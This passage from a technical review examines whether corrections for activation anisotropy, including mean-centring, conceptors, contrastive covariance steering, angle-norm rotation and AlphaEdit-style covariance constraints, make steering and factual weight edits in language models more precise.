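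Researchers could compute these measures from the same pairs of examples in a base model and its tuned version, for several dozen behaviours, and check whether the behaviours whose agreement fell also became harder to steer or gained side effects. The Qwen3 and SmolLM3 pairs are a natural place to start, because Macocco and colleagues found that the tuned models in these pairs barely responded to steering. Recording the offset and effective rank at the same layers would show whether anisotropy predicts any of the change that agreement and separation don't.

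## Edits designed to correct for the geometry

If anisotropy makes edits less precise, then removing the common offset or allowing for the uneven spread should make them more precise. Several methods make one of these corrections, so their results test the second half of the hypothesis. But a correction may also change the strength of the edit or repair a flaw in the examples, so a gain in precision isn't proof by itself.

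### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centring is the simplest correction. Jorgensen and colleagues average the hidden states over texts that show the target behaviour, subtract the average over a sample of ordinary training text, and add the result to the last token's hidden state at one layer.

Mean-centring improved steering with function vectors in GPT-J, a pretrained model with 6 billion parameters. Function vectors make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. An uncentred function vector is the average hidden state at the end of prompts that list examples of the task. Steering with this vector at layer 15 gave 29.2% accuracy over six tasks. Subtracting the average hidden state for ordinary text raised accuracy to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating English words into French.

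In the earlier example, the offset $\mu$ is three times as long as $f$, the component that represents the behaviour (here, the task). Adding $\beta(\mu + f)$ to an ordinary hidden state increases its offset to $(1+\beta)\mu$ and adds a task component $\beta f$, which stays less than a third as long as the offset however large $\beta$ is. Adding only $\beta f$ leaves the offset at $\mu$, so the two are equally long when $\beta = 3$.

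Jorgensen and colleagues therefore expected centring to help most in the most anisotropic models, where the offset is largest. But differences in random-pair cosine between layers did not predict the gain, and at some layers centring didn't help at all, possibly because the model can't use a task vector there, even a cleaner one. They also found a much smaller offset in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, so running the same tasks on both would be a useful second test. The results show that a vector containing the offset steers badly, but not that a larger offset makes steering worse.

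### Replacing the vector with a soft projection

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, used the same tasks to test an edit that takes the spread into account. They stack $n$ hidden states from the task prompts as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute

$$R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}, \qquad C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

The matrix $C$ is called a conceptor, and the constant $a$ is its aperture. During generation they replace the hidden state $h$ with $\beta C h$, where $\beta$ sets the strength. The conceptor multiplies the component of $h$ along a direction by $\lambda/(\lambda + a^{-2})$, where $\lambda$ is the mean square of the task's hidden states in that direction, whereas an ordinary projection would keep each component entirely or remove it. With $a = 0.1$, the best value in most of their experiments, the conceptor keeps 99% of a component with mean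 square 10,000, half of one with mean square 100 and 1% of one with mean square 1.

The table shows accuracy in GPT-J for the best layer and settings of each method.

| Task | Addition | Addition, centred | Conceptor | Conceptor, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalising | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
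| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

Centring raised the score for addition by about 15 points on average, but the score for the conceptor by only one. The conceptor still scored 15 points higher than centred addition, although some of this difference may come from having a second setting to tune.

This doesn't support the view that an uneven spread is harmful, because a conceptor makes the hidden states more uneven. It keeps the dominant directions and shrinks the rest, whereas whitening shrinks the dominant ones. The uncentred version may depend on the offset. In the example above, the task's mean is $\mu + f$, and projecting an ordinary state's offset $\mu$ onto that mean gives $0.9(\mu + f)$, which is nearly the full task component. Without an offset, the projection would be close to zero. The centred version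 performed equally well, however, so the offset can't be the whole explanation. Postmus and Abreu measured only accuracy on the target tasks and left the effect on other abilities to future work.

### Removing variation that other concepts share

A difference of means contains no common offset, but it does contain every other systematic difference between the two sets of examples, such as topic or length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* introduces a method, contrastive covariance steering (CCS), that filters these out by comparing the target concept with many others:

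1. Compute the mean hidden state $m_c$ for each concept $c$, and average these means into a grand mean $m_G$.
2. For each concept, compute the scatter $S_c$, the average of $(h - m_G)(h - m_G)^\top$ over its examples. This includes both the variance within the concept and its distance from the grand mean.
3. For the target concept $t$, subtract the average scatter of the others, multiplied by a weight $r$: $A_t = S_t - r\,\bar S_{\text{others}}$.
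4. Take the $k$ eigenvectors of $A_t$ with the largest eigenvalues, and project $m_t - m_G$ onto the space they span. The result is the steering vector.

The weight $r$ matters when some axes have much more variance than others. Suppose one axis has variance 1,000 in every concept, and the target differs from the others by 2 along another axis with variance 1. With $r = 1$ and exact covariances, the dominant axis scores 0 in $A_t$ and the useful one scores 4, so the method keeps the useful one. But with 100 examples, the estimate of the dominant variance has a standard error of about 141, which can easily push that axis to the top. With $r = 3$, the dominant axis scores about −2,000 and the useful one 2, so sampling error no longer affects which axis ranks higher. This may be why choosing $r$ separately for each concept raised the method's score on AxBench, a steering benchmark, from 0.61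 to 0.75 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

In AxBench, a model writes about a given concept while following an unrelated instruction. The score combines ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2, so it falls if steering damages the rest of the answer. For the instruct version of Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.17 without steering, 0.48 with a difference of means, 0.53 with the best other steering method and 0.84 with CCS. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored 1.03. CCS also beat every other steering method on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. For personality and emotion, the comparison included only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%, so a method could not win by steering harder at the expense of either.

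A test of whether the projection removes unwanted content used ten AxBench concepts, with about 90% of the examples drawn from one group of topics. Without the projection, this imbalance lowered the score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction. With the projection, the cosine was 0.071 and the score was 0.543, which is 88% of the projection's score on balanced examples. Removing the known topic direction by hand gave a score of 0.583.

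This is good evidence that unrelated content in a steering vector does harm. But the harm came from an imbalance of topics in the examples, not from the shape of the activation distribution, so balancing the topics would also have prevented it.

On AxBench, the projection added 0.17 to 0.19 to the score of a vector measured from the grand mean, which implies that centring on the grand mean had itself added roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The gain from centring may well come from removing something that texts about any concept share and concept-free texts lack. Consistent with this, adding five to ten other concepts to the comparison brought most of the benefit. Removing the common offset can't explain the gain, because the offset also cancels in the ordinary difference between the target and a concept-free set.

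### Separating direction from length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Let $s$ be the unit steering vector and write the hidden state as

$$h = \ell\,\big(c\,s + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;q\big)$$

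where $\ell$ is its length, $c$ its cosine with $s$, and $q$ a unit vector perpendicular to $s$. Rotation changes the cosine to a target $\gamma$ and keeps the length:

$$h \mapsto \ell\,\big(\gamma\,s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\;q\big)$$

Addition can reach the same cosine if one chooses the strength separately for each token. But addition leaves the part along $q$ unchanged, so the hidden state must grow by a factor of $\sqrt{(1-c^2)/(1-\gamma^2)}$. Rotation avoids this growth by shrinking the part perpendicular to $s$. The table gives the sizes for a hidden state that starts perpendicular to $s$.

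| Target cosine | Push needed, relative to length | Length after addition | Perpendicular part after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

At high target cosines, rotation raised perplexity far more than matched addition did, and it lowered accuracy more on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Aparin and Gaintseva then rotated the hidden states and multiplied their length by a fixed factor. At a cosine of 0.7, a factor of 1.2 gave about 1.8 times lower perplexity than rotation alone, while the effect on the target behaviour changed by at most about 2.5 points. This was the largest factor they tried, so the best value may be higher.

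They suggest that a longer hidden state has more capacity for information other than the steered concept. But lengthening the whole vector doesn't change the concept's share of it, and the next block first divides by the length. The block therefore computes the same update regardless of length, and adding that update to a longer vector changes its direction less. If strong steering makes these updates erratic, reducing their relative size would help. However, when they added a vector of fixed strength to every token, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

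The offset affects any method that sets an angle, because angles depend on the position of the origin. In the cloud where the offset has length 3 and the remaining variation has length 1, reaching a cosine of 0.7 with a vector perpendicular to the offset takes a push of about 3.1. Subtracting the mean first would reduce that push to about 1. So if fine-tuning lengthened the offset, the same target angle would require a stronger edit in the tuned model.

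Aparin and Gaintseva also trained classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Scaling every hidden state to unit length barely changed the classifiers' accuracy, and classifiers that used only the length did little better than chance. These results are partly expected in the Llama and Qwen models, since their hidden states have similar lengths in the middle and later layers. Lengths varied much more in Gemma, so the results there are more informative.

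### Steering only the largest coordinates

The corrections so far treat at least some large components as a nuisance. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that the coordinates with extreme values are specialised and useful. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in every layer and measured accuracy on each MMLU subject. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with the coordinates ranked separately for each subject.

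| Model | Unaltered accuracy | Most harmful coordinate | Second | Tenth | Hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 73.3% | −51.3 | −34.6 | −4.3 | −1.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruct | 56.5% | −14.6 | −9.7 | −4.1 | −2.3 |

Picking the worst of thousands of coordinates using only 50 questions per subject exaggerates the fall, but probably only modestly. The coordinate with the largest average magnitude was chosen on separate questions, and it still produced a fall of 11.4 points.

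Qwen's accuracy of 22% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the edit seems to have broken the model in general. The damage therefore doesn't show that the coordinate holds knowledge about a subject. Zeroing an extreme coordinate removes its average value as well as its variation. It also shortens the hidden state, which the next block normalizes by dividing by its length. If the coordinate supplies 90% of the squared length, zeroing it makes every other coordinate about 3.2 times larger after normalization. Setting the coordinate to its mean instead of zero would mostly avoid both problems. These differences may also explain why removing the ten leading principal directions barely affected pretrained models in the science-question test described earlier.

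Roh and colleagues then used the large coordinates for steering in three steps:

1. For each subject, rank the coordinates by average magnitude over 50 questions.
2. Compute a steering vector as the mean hidden state on questions that the model answered correctly minus the mean on those it answered incorrectly.
3. Set the vector to zero outside the top $k$ coordinates and add it as usual.

In Gemma-2-2B, this raised accuracy on 50 other questions per subject by 3.09% on average, compared with 1.51% for the full vector. It did better than the full vector in 34 of the 57 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 18.

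One question is worth two points, so the average advantage is less than one question per subject. Roh and colleagues also report the best result over all settings, which favors the restricted method because it has an extra parameter to tune, $k$. Suppose accuracy varied between settings by chance alone, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 independent settings would gain about 2.3 points on average and the best of 25 about 3.9, and the difference between those gains is as large as the advantage they found. They did not test an equally large random set of coordinates in this experiment. The masking result is a good reason not to delete extreme coordinates carelessly, but the evidence for steering along them is weak.

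### Covariance and null-space constraints in weight edits

Weight editing offers a more direct test, since ROME and its extension to many facts, MEMIT, already correct for the covariance of a matrix's inputs, or keys. For new keys $K_1$ with desired outputs $V_1$, MEMIT changes the matrix $W$ by

$$\Delta = E K_1^\top\big(\lambda K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\big)^{-1}, \qquad E = V_1 - WK_1$$

where the columns of $K_0$ are keys from background text and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to protect them. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces this penalty with a constraint. It finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$ with eigenvalues below a threshold $\tau$, builds the projection $P$ onto them, and allows only updates of the form $\Delta P$. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, the edit could not change the output for any background key. AlphaEdit also penalises the size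 of the update and any interference with earlier edits.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to each of several models, in batches of 100. Efficacy is the share of edited facts for which the model prefers the new answer. Specificity is the share of similar but unedited facts for which it still prefers the correct answer.

| Model | Efficacy, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
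|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 7.8% → 99.3% | 89.5% → 69.0% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% → 99.8% | 83.4% → 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.7% → 99.8% | 84.0% → 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.8% → 45.3% | 86.1% → 55.2% |
| Phi-3-3.8B | 46.4% → 48.9% | 54.5% → 49.7% |

The first two rows match the original results closely, but specificity in Llama3 fell by 20 points despite the constraint. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was between 48% and 49% in all four models Suresh and Hariharan tested at that scale, about what a model with no preference between the two answers would score. They suspect that the failures in Gemma-2 and Phi-3 come from architectural differences, such as Gemma's extra normalization after the feed-forward network.

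Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, explain why the protection is incomplete. In practice $K_0K_0^\top$ has no zero eigenvalues, so AlphaEdit treats all those below about 0.02 as zero. Over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the change in the outputs for background keys kept growing and often exceeded MEMIT's. A simple bound shows what controls it:

$$\|\Delta P K_0\|_F \le \sqrt{\tau}\;\|\Delta P\|_F$$

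where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For $\tau = 0.02$, the leak can reach 14% of the size of the total update. So even with the projection in place, it matters how large the accumulated update becomes. If 2,000 equal updates are mutually perpendicular, the total is 45 times as large as one of them, and if they all point the same way it is 2,000 times as large. Liu and colleagues prove that penalising interference with earlier edits keeps the total smaller, provided that the edits don't conflict.

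*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested the projection directly. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen of the thousands of directions exceeded the threshold $\tau$, so $P$ was close to the identity matrix. Removing the projection left efficacy, generalisation to paraphrases and specificity nearly unchanged over most of the range of penalties on update size. Raising that penalty from $10^{-5}$ to 10 turned a collapse into good performance. Lowering $\tau$, so that the projection removed more of the dominant directions, made the edits more specific, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The dominant directions evidently also carry some of the information that identifies the edited subject.

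Yang and colleagues' method penalises changes to a weight more heavily when the model's predictions are more sensitive to that weight. For one token, the gradient for weight $W_{ij}$ is the $j$-th input times the gradient at the $i$-th output, so the penalty reflects both how large the inputs are and how much later layers depend on the outputs, whereas covariance reflects only the inputs. Compared with AlphaEdit, the method raised specificity by 2.4 points in Llama-3, 0.3 in Qwen2.5 and 0.6 in Olmo-3.

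Other evidence suggests that the covariance can matter a great deal in some models. *Moir* (2026) compares AlphaEdit with covariances estimated from two different corpora. In Qwen3, a combined score for general abilities was about 0.20 with WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and about 0.60 with the other corpus. With WikiText, performance on mathematics and coding tests fell almost to zero. In OLMo2 and Llama3, the choice of corpus made little difference. Activations may hardly vary in encyclopedia text along directions that matter for mathematics and code, in which case AlphaEdit would treat those directions as free to change. Yang and colleagues' result is compatible with these findings because they tested the projection in Llama3, where *Moir* also found little effect from the corpus.

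Editing sometimes works better without the covariance. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports experiments with several edits to one subject. With the usual covariance, rewording the prompt shifted the edited output by 26.1 on average, more than the 23.3 that the edit could tolerate. Replacing the covariance with the identity matrix reduced the shift to 17.4. Combining this change with a more robust way of choosing the new outputs raised efficacy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 75.5% to 86.7% and barely changed specificity (63.8% to 63.3%).

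Specificity survived because keys for two different subjects had a cosine of only about 0.04. Even a simple rank-one edit would therefore pass on about 4% of its change from one subject to the other, compared with 90% in the earlier example. However, replacing the covariance with the identity can also change the overall strength of the penalty, which mattered most in Yang and colleagues' tests.

### Whether corrections help tuned models more

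None of these studies compared how much a correction helps the base and tuned versions of the same model, for either steering or factual edits. The experiments with function vectors used pretrained models, while the tests of CCS, FisherEdit and the identity covariance used post-trained ones. Aparin and Gaintseva included both versions of Llama-3.1-8B but pooled their steering results across all seven models.

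If fine-tuning makes anisotropy more harmful, as hypothesized, the same correction should improve specificity more in the tuned model than in its base, at strengths that produce equal intended effects. The closest results, from the text encoders discussed earlier, show the opposite pattern. Whitening and removing the dominant directions both helped before tuning, but afterwards they mostly had no effect or did slight harm. Those tests measured accuracy on tasks close to the training, so the results may not apply to the side effects of steering.

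For weight edits, the comparison could mostly use existing methods. One could estimate covariances for a tuned model and its base model from the same text, edit the tuned model once with each covariance, and compare the specificity of the two edits.
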